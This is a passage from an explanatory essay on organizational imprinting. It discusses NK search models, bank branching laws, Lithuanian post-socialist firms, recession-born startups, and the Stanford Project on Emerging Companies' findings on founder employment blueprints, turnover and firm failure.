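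An organization can also fail partway through a change that would have worked. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, used an NK model to study selection on current performance while organizations are still searching. Selection sometimes eliminated organizations that would have done well later, though less often when performance was steadier. A group of organizations with worse long-run performance can therefore make up most of the survivors if its performance is steadier. In the workshop example, a bank that looks only at current earnings would lend to the firm that stays at 6 and refuse the one that has dropped to 5 on its way to 9.

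This gives the inertia argument some independent support, because reliable organizations gained an advantage in Levinthal and Posen's simulation without a built-in rule that they survive. A real bank might also read the workshop's plans, but it would still have to judge them largely from past and current results.

Managers may be able to make later changes easier by redesigning the organization. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture*, simulated managers with limited foresight who could move tasks between departments and improve individual choices. The success of redesign depended heavily on how the tasks were connected, and redesign was more feasible and effective where they formed a hierarchy, with some decisions setting limits on others. Redesigning the organization and improving individual choices generally reinforced each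 other.

Founders may therefore leave behind both a set of choices and a pattern of how those choices depend on one another. In the earlier calculation, dividing one group of ten choices into two independent groups of five reduces the expected number of peaks from 93 to 28. At Zeiss, Ernst Abbe separated optical from mechanical work, which may have made it easier for each side to change its methods without disrupting the other.

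### What the model leaves out

Levinthal's model represents a founder only as a starting position, so it can explain why a choice lasts but not why the founder made it. The payoffs are random numbers, so the simulations show that interdependence can make early choices persist, but they don't measure how much interdependence real organizations have.

The model also leaves out internal politics. Its organizations accept any change that raises the payoff, but a craftsman whose job would go to an engineer has good reason to object, even if the workshop as a whole would earn more. Real organizations can therefore fail to change even when their choices are independent and each change would benefit the organization as a whole.

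The lack of foresight is a more serious limitation. Anyone who could see all eight payoffs would accept a year at 5 to reach 9. Real managers make plans, borrow money and study competitors, so they can sometimes cross a dip that would stop local search. But foresight becomes much harder as the number of choices grows. Twenty yes/no choices allow more than a million forms, and managers have to guess the payoffs of nearly all the forms they have not tried.

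In later models, organizations have more to guide their search. *The Value of Moderate Obsession* adds a preferred direction and examines how much it matters whether that direction is right. A workshop owner convinced that calculation is the future might accept a year of losses to get there, but if the owner is wrong, those losses bring no benefit. Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, study reference points, the standards against which an organization judges its performance. A workshop earning 6 has a reason to look beyond its immediate options if its owner remembers earning 10, but not if the owner compares 6 only with 4 and 5.

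Organizations can also change several things at once. If the workshop hires engineers and adopts calculation together, its payoff rises directly from 6 to 7. This avoids the dip, but the managers have to find the right combination. Of the three possible pairs of changes, only this one helps. An organization with ten choices has 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more changes. It also has to make the changes together, which Hannan and Freeman would expect to cause the most disruption.

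In the basic model, an organization cannot influence its environment. In *Searching, Shaping, and the Quest for Superior Performance* (2017), Gavetti, Helfat and Marengo argue that firms can change the payoffs for themselves and their competitors. The workshop might persuade customers to value handmade instruments again, making its original form profitable without any internal change. The founder's choice would then last because the firm had changed its environment to suit it.

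### Interdependence or attachment to the past

An organization may keep its founder's choices after they stop being profitable because the choices depend on one another or because its members are attached to the founder's way of working. If the choices are interdependent, managers need to coordinate several changes and find money to cover losses during the transition. If attachment is the obstacle, a single change might improve results immediately, but managers have to persuade people to accept it.

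Researchers could distinguish interdependence from attachment by comparing features within the same organization. If interdependence is the cause, closely connected features should last, while those that affect little else should change quickly. Attachment should instead preserve the features people care about most, even a ceremony that no other work depends on. Researchers would need to measure both before the environment changes, since people may grow fond of a feature simply because it has survived.

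The results of partial changes would be more direct evidence of why early choices are hard to undo. If those choices depend on one another, firms that replace only their staff should do worse, while firms that replace staff and methods together should do better. If attachment to the original choices is the only obstacle, replacing the staff alone should help. Comparing firms that chose to change could mislead, because better-run firms may be more likely to coordinate their changes. A law that forced some firms to change one feature and left similar firms alone would provide a cleaner test. Histories of start-ups that abandoned their original strategies can also help if they record what else the firms changed and when.

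The arrival of a leader from outside is another way to test whether attachment or interdependence makes early choices hard to undo. If attachment is the cause, change should become easier as the people attached to the original strategy leave. If interdependence is the cause, single changes should still fail under the new leader because the practices they need to fit with are still in place. The test is imperfect because boards often hire outsiders when they already want change, and a newcomer may bring enough new staff or money to change several things at once.

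The Zeiss managers who started again in the west after 1945 had an unusual chance to change many things at once, yet they rebuilt much of the old structure. They may have done so out of attachment, but the old structure was designed around the skills of the people who came with them, so it may still have been the best one available.

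## Technology and economic conditions at the time of founding

Founders who start organizations in the same year and place face the same technology, laws and credit market, whatever their beliefs. If the period leaves an imprint, these organizations should share features that date from their founding, even when their founders are very different.

### Air travel and company directors

Large companies often share directors. Someone on a bank's board may also sit on a steelmaker's. In *The Pressure of the Past* (2003), Christopher Marquis compared these links across American cities. In cities where the business community had formed before air travel, companies shared more of their directors with other local companies. Before there were airlines, a director from the other side of the country might have spent days on a train to attend one meeting, so companies had good reason to choose people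 nearby. The local networks persisted even after air travel removed that reason.

Marquis attributes this to imitation of accepted local practice. A new company in an old business city can see respected firms taking directors from one another, and does the same. The imprint therefore belongs to the city's business community and could outlast every company that helped create it. At Zeiss, by contrast, employees passed on the founders' practices within a single firm.

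A company founded in 1985 in an old business city could fly in directors from anywhere, so the technology of the time gave its founders little reason to prefer local ones. If its board is still mostly local, either imitation or some other feature of the city must explain it.

One such feature is the number of companies based there. Suppose a country has 500 large companies that share directors entirely at random. In a city with 50 of them, about 10 percent of each company's links would be local, compared with less than 1 percent in a city with five. If older cities have more headquarters, their networks will look more local even without imitation, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the number of headquarters. Directors in older business communities have also had longer to get to know one another.

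### Banks under different branching laws

American branching laws differed between states, so banks can help separate the effects of founding conditions from those of age. Two banks could open in the same year, one free to open branches throughout its state and the other limited to a single office. Because the two banks are the same age, age cannot explain why one later buys more banks than the other.

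The main strength of Marquis and Huang's study of bank acquisitions after deregulation is its large sample. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), it covered about 25,000 banks that existed between 1978 and 2001, with more than 200,000 observations, or roughly eight per bank. Banks founded in states that allowed statewide branching were over 43 percent more likely to acquire other banks than those founded elsewhere. This is a relative difference, so if 2 percent of banks founded elsewhere made an acquisition in a given year, about 2.9 percent of banks from statewide-branching states would have done so.

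In *Acquisitions as exaptation*, Marquis and Huang attribute the difference to banks' skill at managing distant offices. They call the later use of this skill in acquisitions "exaptation", a term from biology. Bank of America, based in San Francisco, opened branches in Los Angeles early on. To manage them, it developed a network of auditors, regular reporting, shared collection procedures and a system for routing checks. A bank that buys a competitor in another state needs much the same things.

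Other founding conditions also mattered. HKUST reports that banks made fewer acquisitions if they came from states with poor roads and few cities, or from states where people distrusted large organizations. Marquis and Huang measured this distrust by the number of farms per person, membership of the Grange (a farmers' movement) and votes for Progressive candidates. The result for roads fits their explanation well, since banks get little practice in running distant branches that are hard to reach, even if the law permits them.

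But poor, rural states may also have produced banks with less money to spend on acquisitions. Marquis found in *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, an earlier version of the research, that banks founded in states with greater economic resources were more likely to acquire others, even after he controlled for current conditions. A state's wealth when a bank was founded therefore seems to have had its own effect on acquisitions.

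States also differ in lasting ways that controls can't fully capture. A stronger test would use changes in the law. Suppose one state permits branching in 1930 and its neighbor never does. If banks founded after 1930 later make more acquisitions than older banks do in the first state, but not in the second, neither the banks' ages nor lasting differences between the states can easily explain the result.

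### Lithuanian firms after socialism

In Lithuania, nearly all the rules governing firms changed at once. Until 1990, state planners set each firm's output and guaranteed its sale, so managers had little reason to worry about cost or quality. *The Impact of Socialist Imprinting and Search on Resource Change* (Kriauciunas and Kale, 2006) examined whether firms from that period had trouble adapting to a market economy. The study identified 195 firms founded in 1986 or earlier, using lists of the country's largest firms in 1998 and 1999, and 67 of them completed a survey in 2000 and 2001.

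Managers described the changes their firms had made since 1990 in six areas: quality assurance, training, wages, marketing, technology and products. They rated each change against five goals, such as satisfying customers, which gave a success score of up to 25. The average was 16.1. They also rated their reasons for making the change, and Kriauciunas and Kale used these answers to measure two kinds of imprint:

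| Imprint | What counted as a sign of it |
|---|---|
| Socialist market | Giving little weight to quality, productivity and cost |
| Socialist institutional | Giving great weight to the law, the management structure, employees' demands and union demands |

Firms with a stronger market imprint reported that their changes were less successful. Each extra point on the imprint scale was associated with a success score about 1.8 points lower, controlling for firm size, exports, industry and area of change. An imprint one standard deviation stronger therefore corresponded to a score 2.6 points lower, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The institutional imprint had no clear effect.

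Changes to wages scored about 7 points lower than changes to products, and changes to training nearly 4 points lower. Kriauciunas and Kale suggest that practices involving employees may be harder to change. They also point out that the goals were mostly about customers and competitors, and that a new wage system may take a long time to affect either.

Firms that hired help from established market economies reported more success than those that relied on their own knowledge or on help from formerly socialist countries. Western help was especially valuable where the market imprint was strong, but it was associated with less success where the institutional imprint was strong. Kriauciunas and Kale think this is because Lithuania's laws and institutions changed more slowly than its markets, so Western methods did not yet fit them. But when they analyzed the smaller firms separately, neither the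 imprints nor the source of help had a statistically significant effect.

These results are weak evidence that founding conditions caused the difficulties. Nobody measured the firms under socialism, so the imprint is inferred from what managers said ten years after socialism ended. A British manager in 2000 might also have changed a wage system because a union demanded it. The measure of the market imprint also overlaps with the measure of success, because a manager who cares little about quality is unlikely to satisfy customers well, wherever the firm began.

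The way Kriauciunas and Kale handled missing answers may have made the relationship look stronger. When a manager answered only some of the items on a scale, they filled the gaps with the lowest rating, so someone who skipped questions could appear both indifferent to quality and unsuccessful at change.

The sample also includes ten firms founded before 1940. Kriauciunas and Kale kept these firms because they believed war and nationalization had given them a new imprint. This is plausible, but it means the results concern long exposure to socialism as much as founding. In *The impact of current and founding institutions on strength of competitive aspirations*, Shinkle and Kriauciunas (2012) later studied how strongly firms in Central European economies aspired to compete. They also found that founding institutions tempered firms' adaptation to new ones.

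Kriauciunas and Kale suggest comparing the socialist-era firms with firms founded after 1990. That would be an improvement, but any difference between the two groups could come from their ages. At the end of 2000, every firm in their sample was at least 14 years old, while firms founded after 1990 were at most nine.

### Age, calendar year and founding year

An organization's age is the current year minus its founding year, so researchers cannot change one of these while holding the other two constant. Comparing organizations founded in different years when they are the same age rules out age as an explanation for their differences, but the organizations reach that age at different times.

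Suppose researchers measure the share of local directors on company boards in 1990 and again in 2010:

| Company founded in | Local directors in 1990 | Local directors in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 60% (age 40) | 60% (age 60) |
| 1970 | 50% (age 20) | 50% (age 40) |
| 1990 | Not measured | 40% (age 20) |

Each generation starts with a different share of local directors and keeps it for twenty years, exactly as imprinting would predict, but the same figures could appear even if the founding date had no effect. Suppose companies add 5 percentage points of local directors for every decade they age, as they settle into their cities, while cheaper travel reduces the share at all companies by 5 points per decade. The two trends cancel out, so each company's share stays the same, but in any given year older companies have a higher share than younger ones.

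A short formula shows why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose the outcome depends on all three quantities in a straight line:

Outcome = A × age + P × current year + C × founding year

Age equals the current year minus the founding year, so adding any number to A and C and subtracting it from P changes no prediction. In the example, the imprinting explanation sets A and P to 0 and C to −0.5 percentage points per year. Adding 0.5 to A and C and subtracting it from P gives the explanation without an imprint. To choose between the two explanations, researchers need a further assumption, such as that age makes no difference after the first ten years.

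The problem applies only to steady trends. If companies founded in 2009 differ from those founded in 2008 and 2010, and the gap remains year after year, steady effects of age and calendar time cannot explain it. A short shock such as a recession therefore provides better evidence of imprinting than a gradual change in technology. In Marquis's cities, a sharp drop in local links between communities formed just before air travel became common and those formed just after would be more convincing than a steady decline from the oldest communities to the youngest.

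Founding conditions that vary within a single year also help, which is why the branching laws are useful. The Lithuanian study uses a survey intended to measure the imprint directly, rather than comparing firms by founding date, so its conclusions depend on whether the survey captured an imprint.

### Firms born in recessions

Economists have studied founding conditions in much larger samples, usually by following employment. *The Growth Potential of Startups over the Business Cycle* (Sedláček and Sterk, 2017) found that the state of the American economy when firms start strongly influences how many people they employ years later. New firms create fewer jobs in recessions, and the shortfall persists as they age. Most of the shortfall arises because the firms are smaller, not because there are fewer of them.

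In a 2014 version of the paper, Sedláček and Sterk grouped firms by year of birth, using records that covered 98 percent of private employment in the United States from 1979 to 2011. The correlation between a group's employment in its first year and at age five was 0.68. Older firms showed at least as much persistence. Among those aged 11 to 15, the correlation between employment and its level ten years earlier was 0.89.

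Sedláček and Sterk compared groups of firms founded in different years at the same age and removed long-run trends. The groups still reached age five in different years, so economic conditions in those years could have affected them. But total American employment showed no persistence after two years, which makes it unlikely that one long slump kept the recession-born firms small. The pattern also appeared within most sectors, so a shift of new firms between industries cannot explain it.

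They then used an economic model to separate the effect of which kinds of firms start up from the effect of the decisions those firms make later. In the model, conditions in the year of birth explain at least 90 percent of the differences in employment between groups of firms born in different years and compared at the same age. Differences in the mix of firms alone would make firms born in 2008 an average of 13 percent smaller at age five than those born in 2006, a loss of about 300,000 jobs. The gap would be almost 20 percent by age 20, though this figure is a prediction because the 2008 firms do not reach that age until 2028.

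The gap widens in the model because most firms start small, whatever their prospects. A business that will never employ more than five people and one that will eventually employ 500 can look alike in their first year. If a recession mainly discourages the second kind from starting, the full effect appears only later, when those firms would have grown.

This is clear evidence of a cohort effect, but not necessarily of imprinting. When credit is expensive, for example, people whose plans take years to pay off may wait, while those opening small shops go ahead. The recession would then change which firms start without changing the firms themselves. To show that the recession leaves an imprint, researchers need to compare similar firms that happened to start at different times.

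The economists Bias and Ljungqvist used the partly random timing of patent decisions to study innovative startups born in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. In the long run, those startups' employment and sales grew more, mainly because fewer of them failed, and they became more inventive. Funding did not explain the difference. Bias and Ljungqvist attribute it to the labor market, because recession startups were better able to keep their founding inventors and build productive research teams around them.

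The two sets of results are compatible, because a recession can reduce the share of new firms with high potential and still help some of those that do start. Bias and Ljungqvist's explanation is also closer to imprinting, since the inventors and their research teams remain after the recession ends. But it applies to innovative startups, which are a small and unusual group.

### How much of a firm's size is settled at birth

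Firms born in the same year also grow very differently. Some causes may exist before a firm opens, such as its business idea or its founder's ambition. Others come later, such as the loss of a large customer. *The Nature of Firm Growth* (Pugsley, Sedláček and Sterk, 2019) estimated how much each contributes, using records of nearly all private employers in the United States from 1979 to 2012. Differences that existed before startup accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in employment in the first year after entry and about 40 percent after twenty years.

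Their method relies on how quickly the correlation between a firm's early and later size declines. The correlation between employment in the first year and at age ten was 0.55. If it had kept declining at the same proportional rate, it would have been about 0.32 by age 19, but it was 0.44. The decline slows because some firms tend toward permanently larger sizes than others, while the effects of many later events fade.

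The main estimates use firms that survived for at least twenty years, which risks survivorship bias. However, the correlations were very similar when Pugsley and colleagues included firms that had closed.

Pugsley and colleagues removed the average differences between birth years and between industries before calculating the 40 percent figure. The figure therefore describes differences among firms that started in the same year and industry, and is not evidence that the founding year itself had a lasting effect. It also covers anything that was already fixed at startup, including a founder's wish to keep the business small.

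Another part of their research does concern the period, and finds that firms born before the mid-1980s grew much faster with age than firms born later. Pugsley and colleagues argue that a change in what happened to firms after startup would have affected old and new firms alike, so the cause must lie in the kinds of firms that started. The published version, by Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley (2021), describes how high-growth startups, known as "gazelles", have disappeared since the mid-1980s. Again, this could mean that fewer people started ambitious firms, not that the same firms would have grown faster if they had started earlier.

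Persistent size is also weaker evidence of imprinting than persistent strategy because it has many ordinary causes. Hiring and training take time, a shop can serve only so many customers, and many owners don't want to expand. In 2011, about 60 percent of American firms older than 25 years had fewer than ten employees. A bakery that employed six people in 1985 and employs six today may have replaced its products, suppliers and methods in between, and employment figures would not show those changes.

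A persistent strategy is more specific evidence of imprinting than persistent employment. If a bakery still delivers bread by hand because its founder did, even though every competitor has stopped and the deliveries lose money, hiring costs and local market size don't explain the practice well. Researchers can also check whether the practice matches conditions in the founding year. But strategies are much harder to measure than employment, so studies of them usually cover far fewer firms.

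### Whether founding effects on survival fade

Conditions at founding may also affect how long a firm survives. In *Founding conditions and the survival of new firms*, Geroski, Mata and Portugal (2010) modeled a firm's risk of failure using both its founding conditions and its later conditions, allowing the effects of the founding conditions to fade over time. They found that founding conditions were important determinants of exit rates and that, in most cases, their effects lasted for several years.

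A market that is crowded when a firm enters is often still crowded five years later. If an analysis leaves out current conditions, the firm's later troubles could look like a legacy of its founding when they come from the competition it faces now.

Whether the effect fades makes a large difference over time. Suppose new firms normally have a 10 percent chance of failing each year, and starting in a crowded market raises this to 12 percent. If the extra risk is permanent, 28 percent of firms from the crowded market survive ten years, compared with 35 percent of the others. If the extra risk halves every two years, 32 percent of firms from the crowded market survive.

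It is hard to measure how quickly founding effects fade because the weakest firms fail first. Suppose half of all new firms are sturdy, with a 5 percent chance of failing each year, and half are fragile, with a 20 percent chance. Starting in a bad year permanently multiplies both risks by 1.5. In the first year, firms founded in the bad year fail 1.5 times as often as the others. After ten years they fail only about 1.2 times as often, because fragile firms make up a smaller share of their survivors. The founding effect seems to have faded by more than half, although the bad start still multiplies each surviving firm's risk by 1.5.

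## Founders' beliefs about how to employ people

Two firms that start in the same year, town and industry can treat their employees very differently. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron and Michael Hannan started in 1994, examined these differences among young technology firms in Silicon Valley. The firms faced much the same laws, investors and labor market, so the researchers could focus on what each founder believed about employing people. They tracked the firms until June 2001 to see what happened when a firm dropped its founder's ideas.

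### The interviews

The project covered makers of computers, software, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors and medical or biological products. Firms needed at least ten employees, because smaller ones have little use for personnel policies. They also had to be no more than about ten years old, so that founders could still remember the beginning. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that 173 of the 376 firms they approached agreed to take part. The typical firm was six years old when interviewers first visited it. Some firms left questions unanswered, so the number of firms varies between analyses.

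Business and doctoral students interviewed each firm's chief executive, who named the founder best able to describe the firm's origins. They asked this founder whether he or she had started the company with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind," and asked the chief executive a similar question about the present. The researchers could compare the two answers to see whether the model had changed, although in many firms the founder was still chief executive.

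*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports that about two-thirds of the founders of the first 100 firms could describe some kind of blueprint for managing people. Almost half had a very clear one. Others rejected the idea, including one who called models "a source of failure for start-ups" and thought a company should succeed first and write down its principles later.

The interviewers did not offer founders any categories to choose from. The researchers read the transcripts afterwards and found that founders differed in three main ways:

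- **Attachment**, or what would keep employees at the firm. Founders relied on a family-like bond (which the researchers call "love"), interesting work, or money.
- **Selection**, or whom to hire. Founders looked for skills the firm needed at once, long-term potential, or a good fit with the firm's values and people.
- **Control**, or how to make sure the work got done. Founders relied on peers and a shared culture, on standards employees had learned in their professions, on formal procedures, or on direct supervision.

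One founder wanted a family-like firm, an idea learned from Hewlett-Packard, where "Bill Hewlett still flipped hamburgers for us at the company picnic." At the other extreme, the founder of an assembly business summed up the employment model as "you work, you get paid."

Two senior researchers classified every transcript independently. When a founder did not clearly favor one option, the researchers recorded a default: interesting work for attachment, skills for selection and peers for control. They settled most of their disagreements the same way. This procedure is consistent, but it can record changes that never happened. If a founder gave a vague answer about control and the chief executive later gave a precise one about formal procedures, the firm would appear to have moved from peer control to formal control.

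### Five common models

With three options for attachment, three for selection and four for control, there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 possible combinations. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, found that 88 of 154 founders, or 57 percent, had chosen one of just five:

| Model | Attachment | Selection | Control | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 32.5% |
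| Star | Work | Potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 3.9% |

A firm on the engineering model might hire a programmer who already knows the right language, give her a difficult problem and rely on her teammates to notice if she isn't doing her share. A star firm would look for the most brilliant graduate it could find and leave him to work as he thought best. A commitment firm would care more about whether a newcomer got on with everyone and planned to stay.

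These models resemble institutions that founders and employees already knew. The star model is much like a university science department, and was common where founders came from that world. In *Labor Pains*, 42.3 percent of firms in medical technology or research began with it, compared with 1.6 percent of other firms. Among the first 100 firms, five-sixths of those with relatives or friends as key partners chose the commitment model, compared with fewer than 30 percent of all firms. This is close to Stinchcombe's idea that founders build organizations from what their society offers them.

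If founders had been spread evenly over the 36 combinations, the five models would have covered only 14 percent of firms. The engineering model's large share is less impressive than it looks, however, because that model consists of the three default answers. Burton also found that 64 of the remaining 66 founders differed from at least one of the five models on only one dimension. In all, 99 percent of founders matched a model or were one dimension away from it. If they had chosen combinations at random, 78 percent would have been that close, because 28 of the 36 combinations are.

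The list of models changed as the project grew. *The Road Taken* divided control into three types, which gave 27 combinations, and identified four common models, including a "factory" model built on money, immediate skills and managerial control. The paper described a plan to check these categories on 72 additional firms. *Labor Pains* instead pooled the old and new firms and replaced the factory model with bureaucracy and autocracy, so it was not an independent test of the original categories.

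### From beliefs to practices

A founder may call a firm a family while employees experience something quite different. The researchers did not interview ordinary employees, but they did ask when each firm had introduced particular personnel practices. *The Road Taken* compares 25 practices across 69 firms, taking account of industry, size and age. Commitment firms were the quickest to check applicants' backgrounds, perhaps because they expected people to stay for years. Star firms were the quickest to offer stock options and to require agreements protecting intellectual property, presumably because they depended on a few people competitors would like to hire. Factory firms were slow to adopt almost all the practices.

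The study compares the star, engineering and commitment models with the factory model on each practice, for a total of 75 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant at the 10 percent level, the study's most lenient threshold, while chance alone would produce seven or eight. The founders' accounts therefore correspond to real differences between firms, even if some individual results are due to chance.

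One of the largest differences was in how soon firms appointed their first full-time personnel manager. Firms with any of the other three models did so at a rate at least eight times that of factory firms, but most of this difference disappeared once Baron and colleagues accounted for the founder's business strategy. This makes the difference harder to interpret, because a founder who planned to compete on new technology might have hired a personnel manager early for that reason, whatever he or she believed about employees.

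The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Building the iron cage* (1999), a study of administrative intensity, meaning how many managers and administrators a firm employs for its size. Baron, Hannan and Burton found that the founder's original model predicted a firm's administrative intensity at the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's model did not. According to a summary on AcaWiki, the results supported their expectation that bureaucratic founders would leave behind more management than founders who favored commitment.

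The founder's beliefs explain the organization better than the current chief executive's do, even though the founder may have left. Imprinting predicts this result, but a delay could explain it more simply. Firms build up their management over several years, so a new chief executive has had little time to change it. The founder's model might predict the number of managers in 1995, and the new chief executive's model might predict it in 2000. These firms were too young for the study to distinguish a lasting imprint from a delay of a few years.

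### How many firms kept the founder's model

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the founder's model with the chief executive's in 156 firms. The category "other" contains every combination outside the common five:

| Founder's model | Firms | Same category under the CEO | Share | Where the rest went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 11 | 7 | 64% | 4 other |
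| Star | 13 | 6 | 46% | 5 other, 1 engineering, 1 bureaucracy |
| Engineering | 49 | 25 | 51% | 12 bureaucracy, 11 other, 1 autocracy |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 | 63% | 2 engineering, 1 other |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 | 60% | 2 other |
| Other | 70 | 48 | 69% | 9 engineering, 8 bureaucracy, 3 commitment, 1 star, 1 autocracy |
| All firms | 156 | 94 | 60% | |

The most common change was to the bureaucratic model, which grew from 8 firms to 26. No firm that started with the commitment model switched to bureaucracy. The differences in persistence between models are too small to support strong conclusions. If two more star firms had kept their model, the star model's persistence rate would have been 62 percent, almost the same as the commitment model's.

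By these figures, 62 firms (40 percent) changed category, yet Hannan and colleagues also state that 49 percent departed from the founder's blueprint. They counted a firm as changed if it differed on even one dimension. By that standard, their more detailed figures show 75 changed firms, or 48 percent. The additional 13 probably switched from one unusual combination to another, which changes the blueprint but leaves the firm in the "other" row. If so, only about 35 of the 48 firms that stayed in that row kept the same blueprint.

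The founders of the other 86 firms had one of the five common models, and 46 of those firms, or 53 percent, kept it. If chief executives' models had been unrelated to the founders' models, only about 14 firms would have had a match. Founders' models therefore persisted much more than chance would predict, at least over the few years the project covers.

Much of this persistence comes from founders who were still in charge. *Labor Pains* reports that 64.3 percent of firms with a founder as chief executive had changed none of the three dimensions, compared with 23.6 percent of firms with a different chief executive. Similarly, in the 2006 data, 42 of the 60 firms that had hired an outsider as chief executive had a new blueprint (70 percent), compared with 33 of the other 96 (34 percent).

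The 23.6 percent figure is more relevant to the imprinting thesis, because an imprint has to outlast the person who created it. Three-quarters of the firms with a new kind of leader had altered the founder's blueprint within about a decade. The founder's departure didn't necessarily cause the change, since a board may replace a founder because it already wants a different model.

Mistakes in classifying the interviews would make blueprints look less stable than they were. To record a firm as unchanged, the researchers had to classify three answers from the founder and three from the chief executive consistently. If they classified each answer correctly 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, about 26 percent of unchanged firms would seem to have changed (1 − 0.95⁶).

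Founders' faulty memories could have widened the gap between 64.3 and 23.6 percent. A founder who still runs the firm may remember its early days as more like the present than they were, while one who was forced out may exaggerate how much the successor has changed it.

The researchers gave several reasons to trust founders' memories. Some founders admitted that their original ideas had been naive, which suggests they weren't just telling flattering stories. In 82 percent of the first firms, someone other than the founder supplied the information about personnel practices, so one person's memory could not have created the link between the founder's beliefs and those practices. The patterns were also no stronger in older firms, where founders were recalling a more distant past. Baron and colleagues add that if people had adjusted their accounts to fit the present, the current chief executive's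 model should have predicted administrative intensity better than the founder's. These are good reasons to believe that founders' answers contain information about the past. They are less useful for judging whether founders who had left remembered it differently from those who had stayed.

### Who left when the model changed

If employees join a firm because of how it treats them, some should leave when it starts treating them differently. *Labor Pains* tests this with annual turnover rates that 101 firms reported for 1991 to 1995. On average, about 13 percent of employees left each year.

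Turnover was higher in firms that had changed more. Baron and colleagues analyzed the square root of the turnover rate, which reduces the influence of extreme values. In their simplest model, the predicted square root is 2.594 for a firm that changed nothing, and each changed dimension adds 0.66. Squaring the predictions gives annual turnover of about 7 percent for an unchanged firm and 21 percent for one that changed all three dimensions. The published difference is 3.92 percentage points, because the researchers squared the gap between the two square roots instead of squaring each prediction and then subtracting. Their estimates imply a difference of about 14 points, more than three times the published figure.

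The effect of changing each dimension was almost the same after controlling for the founder's model, the firm's size and age, its funding and changes of chief executive. With annual turnover of 7 percent, about three-quarters of a group of employees would still be there after four years, compared with fewer than two-fifths at 21 percent.

The type of change also seemed to matter. Five firms that gave up the star or commitment model for an unusual combination had significantly higher turnover than firms that changed nothing. Turnover was also very high when a star firm became a bureaucracy and unusually low when a bureaucracy adopted the engineering model. Each of the last two results comes from a single firm.

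The researchers had no records of who left, so they inferred from the mix of remaining employees that it was mostly senior staff. For each dimension a firm had changed, the share of employees with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years' service was about 4.6 points lower. These differences held after the researchers controlled for the firm's age and recent turnover. This pattern fits the idea that long-serving employees felt the firm had not kept its side of the bargain. However, a firm that had just hired many people would show the same pattern even if no senior employee had left, and the analysis controls for earlier size but not for growth during that final year.

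Departures may also have hurt the business. Among 54 firms with enough data, those with higher turnover had slower revenue growth afterwards.

The bigger problem is that nobody knew when each firm had changed its model. Some of the turnover could have come first, and a chief executive might have changed the model to stop people leaving. Baron and colleagues reply that nobody they interviewed described a change of model as a response to high turnover, although many described such changes as disruptive. They add that some of the changes would have made little sense as a response, since a firm trying to keep its engineers would be unlikely to choose autocracy. This makes reverse causation less likely as a general explanation, but it does not establish the order of events in any particular firm.

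### Changing the model and the risk of failure

The project's best-known result concerns survival. Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms from the time they entered the study until June 2001, and 28 of them failed. Firms that closed down or vanished without a trace counted as failures, as did some that were acquired. Because a sale can be a success or a rescue, researchers who did not know the firm's employment model read press reports of each sale and rated it from 1 (an abject failure) to 5 (an acclaimed success). Sales rated 1 or 2 counted as failures.

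A firm that had changed its founder's model had about three times the hazard of failure of a firm that had changed neither its model nor its leadership. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no clear difference. The table gives the estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published figures:

| What had changed | Firms | Hazard of failure, relative to no change | 95% interval |
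|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63 | 1.0 | |
| Employment model only | 33 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 9.1 |
| Outside CEO only | 18 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 | 1.0 to 9.4 |

(The numbers of firms include two that the failure analysis left out.)

When the hazard of failure is 3.3 times as high, the share of firms that fail by the end of the period is less than 3.3 times as high. For example, if 10 percent of unchanged firms failed, 29 percent of changed firms would fail.

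The intervals are wide because the analysis uses only 28 failures to estimate the effects of 21 variables, whereas a common rule of thumb calls for about ten failures per variable. The comparison with outside chief executives is particularly weak. Only 18 firms hired an outsider and kept the model, and at the average failure rate about three of them would have failed. The data are therefore compatible with a new leader greatly increasing the risk of failure or greatly reducing it. The estimates point towards what Hannan and colleagues predicted, that changing the model would be more dangerous than changing the leader, but a few more or fewer failures could have changed this result.

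The same caution applies to the finding that no firm founded on the commitment model failed. The wider sample included only 11 such firms. If each had faced the average 18 percent risk of failure, the chance that all of them survived would still have been about 11 percent.

The other measures of success gave mixed results. Changing the model had no clear effect on how soon a firm went public. Among the 42 firms that went public after entering the study, those that had changed only their model grew in market value about 5 percent more slowly each month. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years, a firm that kept its model would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed it. They compound the full penalty every month, but in their equation only 98 percent of the logarithm of a firm's value carries over from one month to the next, so differences between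 firms gradually shrink. Accounting for this lowers the ratio to about 3.6, which is still a very large difference to attribute to employment policy.

### Trouble that came before the change

Unlike the turnover study, the failure analysis has the order of events right, because the researchers recorded each change of model before they began counting failures. But, as with the American carmakers, some firms may have changed because they were already in trouble.

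Suppose 50 of 150 firms have a serious hidden problem and 100 are healthy. Changing the employment model has no effect on survival, but troubled firms are more likely to do it:

| | Firms | Changed model | Failure rate | Failures among changed | Failures among unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled | 50 | 40 | 40% | 16 | 4 |
| Healthy | 100 | 35 | 8% | 3 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 75 | 19% | 19 | 9 |

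This imaginary sample is similar to the real one, with 75 firms that changed their model and 28 failures overall. About 25 percent of the firms that changed fail, compared with 12 percent of those that didn't, even though the change itself harmed none of them. A hidden problem this strong would explain a doubling of the risk, and a somewhat stronger one could explain the whole effect.

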